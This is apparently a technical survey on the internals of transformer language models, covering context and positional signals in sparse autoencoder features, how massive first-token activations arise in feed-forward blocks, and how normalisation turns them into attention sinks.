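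Context neurons can also appear to respond to position near the start of a text. If 5% of tokens reveal the context and they occur independently, there is a 60% chance that the first 10 tokens include none of them, but only a 0.6% chance for the first 100. A neuron that detects Commonwealth English will therefore tend to be less active at early positions.

### Measuring how long signals last

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long the signal of a sparse autoencoder feature remains in the residual stream after the feature has been active. Let $q_t$ be the extent to which the residual stream at token $t$ points in the feature's direction. The persistence after $\tau$ further tokens is

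$$R(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[q_{t+\tau} \mid \text{active at } t] - \mathbb{E}[q_t]}{\mathbb{E}[q_t \mid \text{active at } t] - \mathbb{E}[q_t]}$$

If $q$ averages 2 overall, 10 when the feature is active, and 4 a hundred tokens later, then $R(100) = (4 - 2)/(10 - 2) = 0.25$. A value of 1 means the signal has not faded, and 0 means it has returned to its average.

Luo and colleagues measured persistence over distances $\tau$ of 1 to 512 tokens in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They compared ordinary documents with shuffled ones made by joining sentences from different sources. Typical persistence fell roughly as $\tau^{-0.32}$ in ordinary documents and as $\tau^{-0.87}$ to $\tau^{-0.92}$ in shuffled ones. According to these fits, 23% of the signal present after one token remains after 100 tokens in ordinary documents, compared with less than 2% in shuffled ones.

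Shuffling is a useful control because it breaks up the topic but keeps the range of positions the same. For example, if a purely positional feature is always on ($q = 1$) in the first half of a 1,024-token input and always off ($q = 0$) in the second, $R(100)$ is 0.61 for both ordinary and shuffled text. Position therefore cannot explain the difference that Luo and colleagues found, which must come from what the sentences of a document have in common. The near-zero persistence in shuffled text also suggests that position contributes little for a typical feature, though individual features could still be positional. Subtracting the average at the same position, instead of the overall average, would rule this out.

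In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) studied the whole residual stream and found that a weighted sum of the preceding 500 tokens' vectors can reproduce up to 80% of the variance of a token's vector. Not all of this concerns meaning, since 500 random vectors would capture about 22% of the variance of an unrelated vector in a model with 2,304 channels, such as Gemma-2-2B. The sum can also draw on anything else the tokens share, including information about position.

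Lubana and colleagues also found that the number of dimensions needed to describe the vectors at a given position rises steadily through a text, and that the correlation between tokens a fixed distance apart changes. Both vary with position, but the likely cause is that later tokens have more preceding text to draw on.

### Separating slow signals from fast ones

An ordinary sparse autoencoder processes each token separately, and its training does not favour features that stay active across tokens. Lubana and colleagues designed an alternative that divides each vector into a predictable part, which an attention module computes from the preceding tokens, and a novel part made of a few active features. To compare the representations, they used a Fourier transform to split the activations of Gemma-2-2B into slow and fast components with equal energy, then measured how closely each representation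 resembled each component on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Similarity to slow component | Similarity to fast component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary autoencoders | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The separation is clear, but a slow signal may not reflect meaning, because position also changes slowly. To test for meaning, Lubana and colleagues used 50 artificial stories with distinct events. The predictable parts of two tokens were much more similar if the tokens belonged to the same event. Tokens in the same event are also closer together, so even a purely positional signal would produce some difference. But the similarities form blocks that appear to line up with the events, which favours content as the explanation, because similarity would change more gradually if it depended on distance. Comparing pairs of tokens the same distance apart,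 with and without an event boundary between them, would distinguish the two explanations.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, instead trained a fifth of an autoencoder's features to change little between neighbouring tokens. Each training batch contains $N$ pairs of neighbouring tokens from different places in the data. For pair $i$, one half of the added penalty is

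$$-\log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

where $z$ contains the values of the selected features and $s$ is cosine similarity. The penalty is low if a token's features resemble those of its own predecessor more than those of the other pairs' predecessors. The comparison with other pairs is necessary because otherwise features that never changed would be ideal.

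This penalty encourages positional features as well as topic features. If a batch's pairs come from different positions, a feature active around position 300 helps match a token with its predecessor. Drawing all the pairs in a batch from the same position would remove this incentive.

Bhalla and colleagues have separate evidence that the selected features carry meaning. Probes identified the subject of an exam question more accurately from these features than from those of ordinary autoencoders. When the researchers replaced the penalty with one that only discouraged change, probe accuracy fell by 0.07 for the subject and by 0.1 for identifying which question a token came from. Position could contribute to the second result, since tokens from one question are close together.

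It is less certain that the selected features last longer. Bhalla and colleagues measured the largest jumps in each feature between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the residual stream. In Pythia-160M, the average was 0.09 for the selected features and 0.17 for the rest. Luo and colleagues trained the same type of autoencoder and got the opposite result, with 0.18 for the selected features and 0.11 for the rest. For Gemma-2-2B, both teams reported 0.10 for the selected features and 0.15 for the rest. Luo and colleagues also found that their own measure of persistence did not clearly separate the two groups in either model.

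Luo and colleagues let training determine how long each feature lasts. Their autoencoder keeps a running state for every feature,

$$m_t = \lambda m_{t-1} + (1-\lambda) a_t$$

where $a_t$ is the feature's activation at the current token and $\lambda$ is a learned number between 0 and 0.999. Features with a larger $\lambda$ also had a more persistent signal in the residual stream. Among the slowest 1%, the examples concern broad subjects such as cosmology or cancer research, while fast features tend to respond to particular strings.

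The learned memory can be much shorter than the passage. A cosmology feature in Gemma-2-2B has a $\lambda$ of 0.918, so its state halves in about eight tokens unless the feature becomes active again. The state can persist through a long discussion only because cosmological text keeps reactivating the feature. This running state is part of the recurrent autoencoder, not the language model, so a steady state is weaker evidence about the language model than a steady neuron would be. In both models, the activations that feed the slow features' states fluctuate more than those of ordinary autoencoders.

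### Moving a passage to another position

Bhalla and colleagues came close to a direct test when they joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article about *Animal Farm* and a maths question into one input. The most active features changed at the boundaries between the texts, although some stayed active into the next, unrelated text. These changes coincided with the boundaries, so position probably did not cause them. Rearranging the four texts would make the test stronger, because a feature that responds to Darwin's letter should be active wherever the letter appears.

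The same control would work for a context neuron. A researcher could place a French passage at positions 1 to 200 and again at positions 501 to 700, then do the same with an English passage. A neuron that responds only to language should be active on the French passage in both locations, while a purely positional neuron should be equally active on both languages at a given location. If a neuron responds to both language and position, its activity should change when either one changes.

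Moving the passage to a later position requires some preceding text, which can also affect the neuron. The researcher should therefore use several unrelated introductions and leave out the beginning of the passage, where much of the summary still comes from the introduction. In GPT-2, the researcher can also keep the input unchanged and give its tokens the position vectors for 501 to 700. In a model with rotary encoding, adding 500 to every position changes nothing apart from rounding, because attention depends only on the distances between tokens, so the researcher has to move the passage itself.

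## How the first token's activation becomes so large

In many models, a few values in the first token's residual stream become the largest in the network, even though the token has no earlier text to draw on. Researchers have worked out much of how this happens by tracing the calculation through the weights. The earliest blocks turn the first token's vector towards a particular direction. A feed-forward block then greatly amplifies the vector's component in that direction and adds the result to a few channels. Recent papers disagree about how the block detects the direction and how much a single channel or layer can explain.

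### Size, channels and onset

The 2024 paper by Sun, Chen and colleagues covers eight model families, including GPT-2, OPT, Falcon and Llama. Within each model, massive activations occur in the same few channels whatever the text. The table lists absolute values.

| Model | Channels | Largest value | Median | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-7B | 1415 and 2533 | 2,622 | 0.2 | About 13,000 |
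| LLaMA2-13B | 2100 and 4743 | 1,264 | 0.4 | About 3,200 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070 and 3398 | 7,100 | 0.3 | About 24,000 |

In LLaMA2-70B, the largest values exceed 15,000. Massive activations are also rare. For a short sentence, at most four of the about 40,000 values in LLaMA2-7B's residual stream at a given depth are massive.

The values vary little from text to text. Over 100 texts, the two largest in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. In LLaMA2-13B they averaged −1,278 and −788, with standard deviations of 15 and 8.

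The choice of channels seems arbitrary, since even the two Llama models use different ones. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B share channel 2070, so Sun, Chen and colleagues suggested that Mixtral's developers started from Mistral's weights. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions leaves the channels and values largely unchanged.

Massive activations differ from the outlier features that Tim Dettmers and colleagues described in 2022, which are channels with fairly large values at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of these channels had massive activations.

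The first token's large activation values emerge suddenly, within a single layer. This is layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B, layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B and layer 9 in LLaMA2-70B. Gradual accumulation over many layers would not produce such a jump, so researchers could look for the cause in one or two blocks.

### How the first token acquires its own direction

Each block normalises its input, so a feed-forward block can distinguish the first token only if that token's vector points in a distinctive direction. Peng and colleagues traced how this direction develops in Llama-3.1-8B after removing the BOS token, whose vector is the same in every text.

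They ran 1,024 texts of up to 64 tokens through the model. For each layer and position, they calculated the cosine similarity between each text's residual stream and the average over all texts. A value of 1 means that every text produces a vector in the same direction. At the first position, the vectors pointed in fairly similar directions after the first layer. After the second layer, the similarity was close to 1, so the direction depended very little on which token came first.

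Peng and colleagues also looked for the earliest point at which the first token stands apart from the others. They plotted the activations in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, and t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together. The first-position vectors were already separate before the second layer's feed-forward block. They also formed a cluster inside the first layer's feed-forward block, in the output of $W_{\text{up}}$, after the researchers subtracted the contribution of one attention head. The subtraction is exact because the heads' outputs add up. But the model never makes this subtraction itself, so the cluster shows that the information is present but doesn't show that the block uses it.

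The researchers call these two layers the P0-Sink Circuit, where P0 stands for position zero. They start from the causal mask, which makes the first token's attention output a fixed linear map of its own vector. They argue that later tokens average many different vectors, so any direction their outputs share is less consistent.

The paper's formula for the length of the attention output implies that later outputs, rather than the first, point more closely along the direction that all tokens share, because averaging cancels the differences between value vectors. With $a = 0.5$ and even attention, the cosine between the output and the shared direction is about 0.5 at the first position and 0.98 at position 64. The first token's stable direction must therefore come from the learned weights.

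In a related argument, Sun, Canziani and colleagues say that the fixed linear map steers first tokens towards the direction that triggers amplification. A fixed map always gives the same output for the same token, but it need not send different tokens in the same direction. Training must have shaped the map, or the blocks around it, to send them that way.

Some evidence suggests that training shaped the weights in this way. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* compares the weights of $W_O$ in Llama-2-7B's second layer with the first token's variance in each dimension of that matrix's input. The weights tend to be larger where the variance is higher, with an average rank correlation of 0.32. The correlation is moderate, but it means that $W_O$ preserves the first token's difference from other tokens.

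Not every model works this way. Peng and colleagues counted the attention heads that give more than 30% of their attention to the first position. Removing the BOS token from Llama-3.1-8B lowered the share of such heads from 94% to 89%, and made almost no difference from the third layer onwards. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, the share fell from 87% to 2%. They think Mistral relies on the BOS token itself because it was trained with a sliding attention window, which hides the first token from most later ones. However, Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations at the first token in an earlier Mistral-7B release, even without a BOS token. The two studies used different versions of the model, and one measured attention while the other measured activations, so the exception needs further testing.

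### How a feed-forward block amplifies the direction

Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured what each block adds to the residual stream. The massive activations come from the feed-forward block in layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, layer 4 of Llama 2 13B and layer 7 of Qwen3-8B. In Qwen2.5-7B, they come from two feed-forward blocks, in layers 4 and 5.

A SwiGLU neuron multiplies two numbers, which makes very large outputs easier to produce. Let $g_j$ and $u_j$ be the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ that belong to neuron $j$. The neuron's value is

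$$n_j = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_j \cdot \tilde h)\,(u_j \cdot \tilde h)$$

SiLU barely changes large positive inputs. It turns 5 into 4.97, while it turns −5 into −0.03. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in the amplifying block of Llama 2 7B, SiLU leaves the first token's gate values nearly unchanged overall. If it left them exactly unchanged, each neuron's value would be the product of two dot products.

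The block's output in channel $k$ is a weighted sum of these products. If $D_{kj}$ is the weight in $W_{\text{down}}$ that connects neuron $j$ to channel $k$, the output is

$$F_k \approx \sum_j D_{kj}\,(g_j \cdot \tilde h)(u_j \cdot \tilde h) = \tilde h^{\top} U_k\, \tilde h, \qquad U_k = \sum_j D_{kj}\, g_j u_j^{\top}$$

This is a quadratic form, so doubling the input quadruples the output. Transposing $U_k$ does not change the output, so the symmetric matrix $S_k = \tfrac12(U_k + U_k^{\top})$ gives the same output. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, directions along which it only stretches or flips a vector. The output is the sum of the input's squared components along these eigenvectors, each multiplied by the corresponding eigenvalue.

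For the channels with massive activations, one eigenvalue is far larger than the rest. If $\lambda_k$ is this eigenvalue and $s$ its eigenvector, scaled to length 1, then

$$F_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2$$

Normalisation gives $\tilde h$ the length $\sqrt d$, so $s \cdot \tilde h = \sqrt d\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. Squaring this gives

$$F_k \approx \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta$$

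The last line of the derivation in the paper has $\sqrt d \cos\theta$ instead, which does not follow from the line before it.

Because the cosine is squared, a token with a cosine of 0.5 gets an output 100 times as large as a token with a cosine of 0.05. In a model with 4,096 channels and an eigenvalue of 2.5, the two outputs would be 2,560, about the size of the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B, and about 26. For a vector in a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, so the average output would be only 2.5.

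The affected channels also share nearly the same eigenvector, so when a token's vector aligns with it, they all become large together, in a fixed ratio given by their eigenvalues. Any variation in this alignment between texts should therefore change both massive values by the same percentage. The 2024 measurements fit this prediction. The two values' standard deviations are both 5.5% of their means in LLaMA2-7B, and 1.1% and 1.0% in LLaMA2-13B.

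The matrices would be expected to share an eigenvector if a single neuron $j$ produced most of the activation in every channel. In that case, $U_k \approx D_{kj}\,g_j u_j^{\top}$ for each channel $k$, so the matrices differ only by the factor $D_{kj}$. If $g_j$ and $u_j$ also point in the same direction, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues found for the neurons involved, each matrix has only one nonzero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector is the same for all channels.

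*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* identifies such a neuron in Llama-2-7B, neuron 7890 of layer 2. Its rows in $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ have unusually large norms. On the example text, the first token aligns well with the $W_{\text{gate}}$ row and produces a very large value through the $W_{\text{up}}$ row, while later tokens do neither. Most of the neuron's output weights are near zero, but a few are large, including the one for channel 2533. Through these large weights, activity in the feed-forward block becomes a massive activation in the residual stream. If the neuron were active only at the first position, the mutual information test used in the OPT survey would miss it.

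*Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) lists the weight from neuron 7890 to channel 2533 as LLaMA 2 7B's "super weight", a single number whose removal can raise perplexity by orders of magnitude. The paper also reports an experiment in which the matrix containing this weight was compressed and its detail gradually restored. Recovering the super weight was necessary but not sufficient to recover the large activations, so other weights must also contribute.

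Massive activations do not require this squaring, because models with plain feed-forward layers, such as GPT-2, also have them. A plain neuron applies its activation function to a single dot product, so a cosine ten times as large makes its output roughly ten times as large, rather than 100 times. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that massive activations also emerge early in a GPT model and in Pythia-160M, another model with plain neurons. SwiGLU may make the amplification easier, but a network can achieve it in other ways.

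### The gating channel

The quadratic form depends on SiLU leaving the gate values nearly unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in six models in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. For the first token, they measured the cosine similarity between the gate values of all neurons in the amplifying block before and after SiLU, which would be 1 if SiLU changed nothing. They consider the assumption approximately valid only for LLaMA-2-7B.

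The researchers propose that one channel of the block's normalised input, which they call the gating channel, controls the amplification. The table gives their results, with layers counted from 1 and channels and neurons from 0.

| Model | Layer | Gating channel | Value that triggers amplification | Dominant neurons | Similarity before and after SiLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | 894 | Positive | 1417 | 0.86 |
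| LLaMA-2-7B | 2 | 310 | Positive | 10411, 7890 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1395 | Negative | 5601, 3295, 3750 | 0.23 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | Negative | 11696, 1368 | 0.30 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 2 | Negative | 0, 2 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 2 | 717 | Positive | 2427, 198 | 0.92 |

The assumption clearly fails for the two Qwen-based models, but DeepSeek-R1-8B does only slightly worse than LLaMA-2-7B, so the count of one in six depends on the chosen threshold. The test also includes neurons that hardly affect the massive channels, and the quadratic form could still be accurate if SiLU changed only those neurons.

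Mao and colleagues proved a theorem that does not need the assumption. They write the block's input as $h = x e_i + \bar h$, where $x$ is the value in channel $i$, $e_i$ is the unit vector along that channel, and $\bar h$ contains all the other channels. If $x$ grows while $\bar h$ stays fixed, the output is

$$F(h) = x^2 \sum_{j:\,g_{ji}>0} g_{ji}\,u_{ji}\,D_j + o(x^2)$$

Here $g_{ji}$ and $u_{ji}$ are neuron $j$'s gate and up weights for channel $i$, $D_j$ is the neuron's column in $W_{\text{down}}$, and $o(x^2)$ stands for terms that grow more slowly than $x^2$.

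The gate value of neuron $j$ is $x g_{ji}$ plus a constant. As $x$ grows, SiLU leaves this value almost unchanged if $g_{ji}$ is positive and reduces it to almost zero if $g_{ji}$ is negative. The neuron's other factor grows like $x u_{ji}$, so when $g_{ji}$ is positive, the product grows like $x^2 g_{ji} u_{ji}$. When $x$ becomes strongly negative, a similar result holds for the neurons with negative $g_{ji}$ instead.

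The theorem holds for every channel of every SwiGLU block, so it does not by itself explain massive activations. Massive activations also require a channel for which the sum reduces to a few columns of $W_{\text{down}}$, and those columns must have very large entries for only a few output channels.

LLaMA-3.2-1B has such a channel. Mao and colleagues gave the model sequences of five random tokens without a BOS token. In one sequence, the first token was the Czech word "stejně". This token's value in channel 894 was 8.8 in the input to layer 2's feed-forward block, while all its other values were below 2 in magnitude. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in that channel. Only the first token's output contained massive activations, which reach about 400 in this model.

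The researchers then used the weights to calculate, for each of the 2,048 input channels, how much every neuron contributes to the sum in the theorem. Channel 894 had the most concentrated contributions, with 99.98% of their total squared size coming from neuron 1417. That neuron's output column has the same pattern as the massive activations. The actual output for the first token closely matched this column, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, so the theorem is a useful guide even though 8.8 is far from infinite.

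Mao and colleagues also fed the block random vectors. They drew values from a distribution with occasional extremes, gave them random signs, and moved the largest value into channel 894. The output contained massive activations, but not when they moved that value into a different channel, such as 0 or 1742. Using distributions with larger extremes raised the largest output from about 40 to about 400. Random vectors have no meaning or position in a text, so the response must come from the block's weights.

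A further experiment weakens the claim that this channel controls the effect. For ten ordinary sentences, the researchers replaced the first token's value in channel 894 and measured how much attention the token received in the next layer. With the usual value of 8.8, it received 89% of the attention on average. This share stayed about the same for every replacement value down to −2.5, including zero, and fell to about 46% only at −7.5 and below. A strongly negative value can reduce the attention sink, but the sink does not require the usual value.

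Judging by the constant in the proof, the first token's other channels probably also push neuron 1417's gate towards positive values. This would explain why the gate stays open when channel 894 is zero and closes only when the channel is negative enough to outweigh them. Later tokens have values near zero in channel 894 but no massive activations, so their other channels must differ from the first token's. This fits the view of Sun, Canziani and colleagues that the whole direction of the vector matters, although channel 894 may be the largest part of it.

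The method Mao and colleagues used to identify the gating channels is another reason for caution. They chose the channel in which the first and second tokens' average inputs differed most, which yields a channel for any model. The concentration of the effect in a single neuron in LLaMA-3.2-1B is much stronger evidence. In the other five models, the effect is spread across two or three neurons, and the researchers acknowledge that some models may need an explanation with several channels.

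The two accounts may largely describe the same mechanism. Mao and colleagues list neuron 7890 as one of two dominant neurons in LLaMA-2-7B, and *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* identifies the same neuron. Both accounts also predict that the output grows with the square of the input. Measuring how closely the shared eigenvector aligns with channel 310 would show how much of the trigger direction the gating channel captures.

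### Normalisation weights and the emergence layer

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) emphasises the normalisation step before the feed-forward block more. RMSNorm gives every vector the same length, then multiplies each channel by a learned weight. Sun, Canziani and colleagues treat these weights as part of the matrices that follow, which is mathematically equivalent but hides the weights' separate contribution.

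The weights can make one token's vector much longer than another's. Suppose a model has four channels with weights 5, 1, 1 and 1, and two tokens have the normalised vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0). Both vectors have length 2, but after each channel is multiplied by its weight, their lengths are 10 and 2.

Shi and colleagues found that the first token's massive activation arises in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B. After normalisation, the first token's vector is about as long as those of other tokens in earlier layers, but much longer in layer 7, because more of it lies in channels with large normalisation weights. The feed-forward block then amplifies the vector and concentrates it in a few channels. The same layer produced the massive activations for questions, maths problems and ordinary prose, and for inputs from about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens.

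Normalisation weights might also help create the gating channels. Mao and colleagues measured the value of 8.8 in channel 894 after the multiplication by these weights, so a large learned weight could account for some of it. Comparing the values before and after the multiplication would test this.

Shi and colleagues removed the normalisation step and the feed-forward block of layer 7 in turn to separate their contributions. Without the normalisation step, the massive activation still appeared and lasted, but was much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, large values still emerged in the middle of the network, then faded in deeper layers. This second result shows that other layers can also produce large values, contrary to what the paper's title suggests. But removing the feed-forward block also changes the input to every later layer, so the experiment does not show what those layers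 do in the intact model.

The papers mostly agree on which layer massive activations emerge in. For Qwen3-8B, both Shi and colleagues and Sun, Canziani and colleagues identify layer 7. For Mistral-7B, both Shi and colleagues and the 2024 paper identify layer 2.

Researchers disagree about which layer first produces the first token's large activation in Llama-3.1-8B. Shi and colleagues place it in layer 6, and in layer 7 for the instruction-tuned version. Peng and colleagues found a large, stable vector after two layers. Mao and colleagues identified layer 2 in DeepSeek-R1-8B, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Layer 2 seems more likely, because two different methods support it and fine-tuning rarely changes the location.

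### What weights cannot show about purpose

An amplifying block responds to a particular direction in its input, regardless of the token's position. Any vector that points in that direction will trigger it, including a random one. In Llama 2 7B, the vector for the first full stop can also point in this direction. To find out whether a token's position or its meaning causes this, researchers have to vary the token and its position separately.

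Nor can the weights show why training produced the amplifier. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that models store a constant at the first token because it is always available to later tokens. Peng and colleagues suggest that a large vector is useful because its direction stays stable during training. If a training update changes the vector by $\delta$, its normalised version changes by about

$$\frac{\delta_{\perp}}{r}$$

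where $\delta_{\perp}$ is the part of the change perpendicular to the vector and $r$ is the root mean square of its values. If the vector is 100 times as large, the same sideways change turns it only one-hundredth as far. Both purposes are compatible with the same finished weights, and so is the possibility that massive activations are a by-product of training with no purpose of their own.

*Which the Eye Fears* (2026) examines training more directly by splitting one update from AdamW, a standard training algorithm, into parts and calculating whether each part would make the massive channels larger or smaller. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly, would make them smaller, but the rest of the update has a larger opposite effect, so the full update would make them larger at every layer. For comparable channels without massive activations, the full update has almost no effect. The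 calculation covers a single step from an already trained model and changes only one layer at a time, so it can explain why the activations stay large during training better than how they first arose.

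## Why the large activation lasts and how later tokens use it

The first token's massive activations last from layer to layer because most blocks add very little to them. They affect later tokens indirectly, through the key and value vectors that each attention block computes from the first token's normalised residual stream. Normalisation removes the activations' large size but keeps their direction, which is nearly the same for every text.

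### From early layers to late ones

Because each block only adds to the residual stream, a massive activation stays there until a later block cancels it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the values that blocks in the middle of the network add to the affected channels are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations already there. For an activation of 2,600 in LLaMA2-7B, these additions would be about 3 to 26. Rounding can remove the smallest of them. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 are 16 apart, so adding less than 8 to an activation of about 2,600 leaves it unchanged.

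Near the end of the network, one or more blocks add values of about the same size and opposite sign. The table counts attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so even-numbered blocks are feed-forward blocks.

| Model | Number of blocks | Massive activations appear | Massive activations cancel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | Block 4 | Block 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | Block 8 | Blocks 78 and 79 |
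| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | Blocks 8 and 10 | Blocks 54 and 55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | Block 14 | Blocks 70 and 72 |

The massive activations therefore last from layer 2 to layer 31 in Llama 2 7B, and from layer 7 to the last two layers in Qwen3-8B. In Llama 2 7B, the cancelling block works much like the amplifying one. Only these two blocks have weights that can turn a single input direction into huge outputs in a few channels.

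Shi and colleagues observed that Qwen3-4B again produces massive activations at the first token in its last two layers, but did not explain why. They may have been seeing the cancelling outputs, which are also very large.

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* supports the explanation based on addition. When residual connections were removed, massive activations still emerged in early layers but mostly failed to reach later ones. The plateau is less steady in some newer designs. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* studied models that replace some attention layers with linear attention, which needs less computation and keeps a running state. In these models, the token with the largest activation changes more often from one layer to the next.

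### What normalisation does to a very large value

Every block normalises the residual stream before using it. In a model with 4,096 channels, RMSNorm limits each value to at most $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, before the learned weights. The two massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, which average 2,557 and −1,507, become about 55 and −32. An ordinary value of 0.2 in the same vector becomes about 0.004, compared with about 0.7 at a token without massive activations.

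A four-channel model shows how this makes different tokens look alike. Suppose the first word is either "The" or "A", and the amplifying block adds 800 to channel 1 and −600 to channel 2.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The" before amplification | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| "A" before amplification | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| "The" after amplification | 801 | −599 | 1 | −1 |
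| "A" after amplification | 801 | −601 | −1 | −1 |
| "The" after amplification, normalised | 1.602 | −1.198 | 0.002 | −0.002 |
| "A" after amplification, normalised | 1.600 | −1.200 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

The original vectors are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. After amplification and normalisation it is 0.99999, so a later block receives nearly the same input for both words. But the residual stream still contains the difference between the original vectors. If a late block adds −800 and 600, it restores those vectors, and the model can again use the first word to predict the second.

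Real models behave similarly. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the vectors of different tokens with massive activations varied before the amplifying block, but had cosine similarities close to 1 after it. In *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much each channel of the normalised vector varies between texts in the same model. The variance was about 0.0001 for a token with massive activations and about 1 for ordinary tokens. Most of this difference arises because normalisation divides the ordinary channels of a token with massive activations by a number about 150 times larger than usual, which reduces their variance by a factor of more than 20,000.

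Shi and colleagues compared how Qwen3-4B processes inputs from several kinds of task. After layer 7, where the massive activation emerges, the first token's vector had nearly the same direction for every input and kept it through the middle layers. A fixed first embedding cannot explain this stability, because Qwen3-4B has no BOS token.

They suspected that such a rigid vector makes attention less flexible. To relax it, they zeroed some of the first token's channels at the input to attention, starting with those that had the largest learned normalisation weights. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, zeroing 10% of the channels raised the average score on five benchmarks from 64.43 to 64.91. In a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing channels without further training slightly lowered the score on all five benchmarks. The benefit is small and may not extend to other models.

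The model can do without some of the vector's channels, but masking those with the largest activations lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, from 80.3% to 49.2%, which is no better than guessing.

### Why the values might be so large

Normalisation also means that the exact size of massive activations has almost no effect on later blocks. In the four-channel example, adding 8,000 and −6,000 instead of 800 and −600 would barely change the normalised vectors. Some researchers therefore look to training to explain the extreme size.

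Peng and colleagues offer one explanation. They argue that a large vector keeps its direction better during training, so attention heads in every layer could learn to rely on that direction while the weights are still changing. Their argument is purely mathematical and does not establish that training produces large vectors for this reason.

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) focuses on gradients, which training uses to change each weight. Many later tokens attend to the first one, so their gradients accumulate there. Normalisation divides the gradient passing back through it by the vector's root mean square, which is about 46 for the first token in LLaMA2-7B and 0.3 for an ordinary token. A massive activation can therefore reduce the accumulated gradient by a factor of about 150.

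In this account, attention sinks encourage massive activations during training, even though massive activations help produce attention sinks in the finished model. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports a training result that fits this account. Weakening the gradients that pass through the value vectors suppresses massive activations but leaves attention sinks in place.

### How the first token attracts attention

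After normalisation, only the massive channels of the first token's vector are large, so its key in any head is approximately

$$k_1 = W_K \tilde h_1 \approx \sum_{i \in C} \tilde h_{1,i}\, w_i$$

where $C$ is the set of massive channels and $w_i$ is column $i$ of $W_K$. For LLaMA2-7B, this is about 55 times one column minus 32 times another. These two numbers hardly vary between texts, so neither does the key. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys of tokens with massive activations usually occupy only one or two of a head's dimensions, of which there are 128 in Llama 2 7B.

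A fixed key attracts attention only if queries point towards it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in heads with an attention sink, the queries of ordinary tokens are closer to the first token's key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. In other heads they are not, so attention depends more on the content of the tokens.

Chen and colleagues found that, before the head applies its matrices, the first token's normalised vector is roughly at right angles to those of ordinary tokens. $W_K$ pushes the first token's key away from ordinary keys, to a cosine similarity of about −0.55. Ordinary queries then have a similarity of about 0.50 with the first token's key and about −0.20 with ordinary keys.

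These differences are large enough to give the first token most of a head's attention. Suppose a head has 128 dimensions, and all queries and keys have length $\sqrt{128}$, or about 11.3. The attention score is then 11.3 times the cosine similarity, which is 5.7 for the first token and −2.3 for an ordinary token. After softmax, the first token's weight is about 2,750 times that of an ordinary token. Even with 1,000 ordinary tokens in the context, the first token would receive 73% of the head's attention.

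Rotary encoding could disturb this alignment as the distance between two tokens grows. Chen and colleagues found that two coordinates of a head typically supply about 75% of the positive part of the first token's score. In about 80% of cases, the two coordinates belong to the same rotating pair, and they tend to be among the slowest to rotate, around pair 55 of 64.

At the standard rotary speeds, pair 55 turns by only 21 degrees over 1,000 tokens, which would reduce a perfectly aligned score by 7%. Over Llama 2's full window of 4,096 tokens it turns by 86 degrees, so heads that still attend to the first token at that distance need a favourable starting angle or a contribution from other coordinates. Chen and colleagues take the use of slow coordinates as evidence that training protects the fixed vector, but any head would need slow coordinates to attend to a token regardless of distance.

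Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, held three massive channels of Llama-3-8B at fixed values, and the attention sink disappeared. This supports the view that massive activations lead to attention sinks in that model. Li found that the attention sinks in GPT-2 and Pythia-410m depend on other parts of the network. Unlike Llama-3-8B, which uses RMSNorm, these two models use LayerNorm, which subtracts a vector's mean before rescaling it.

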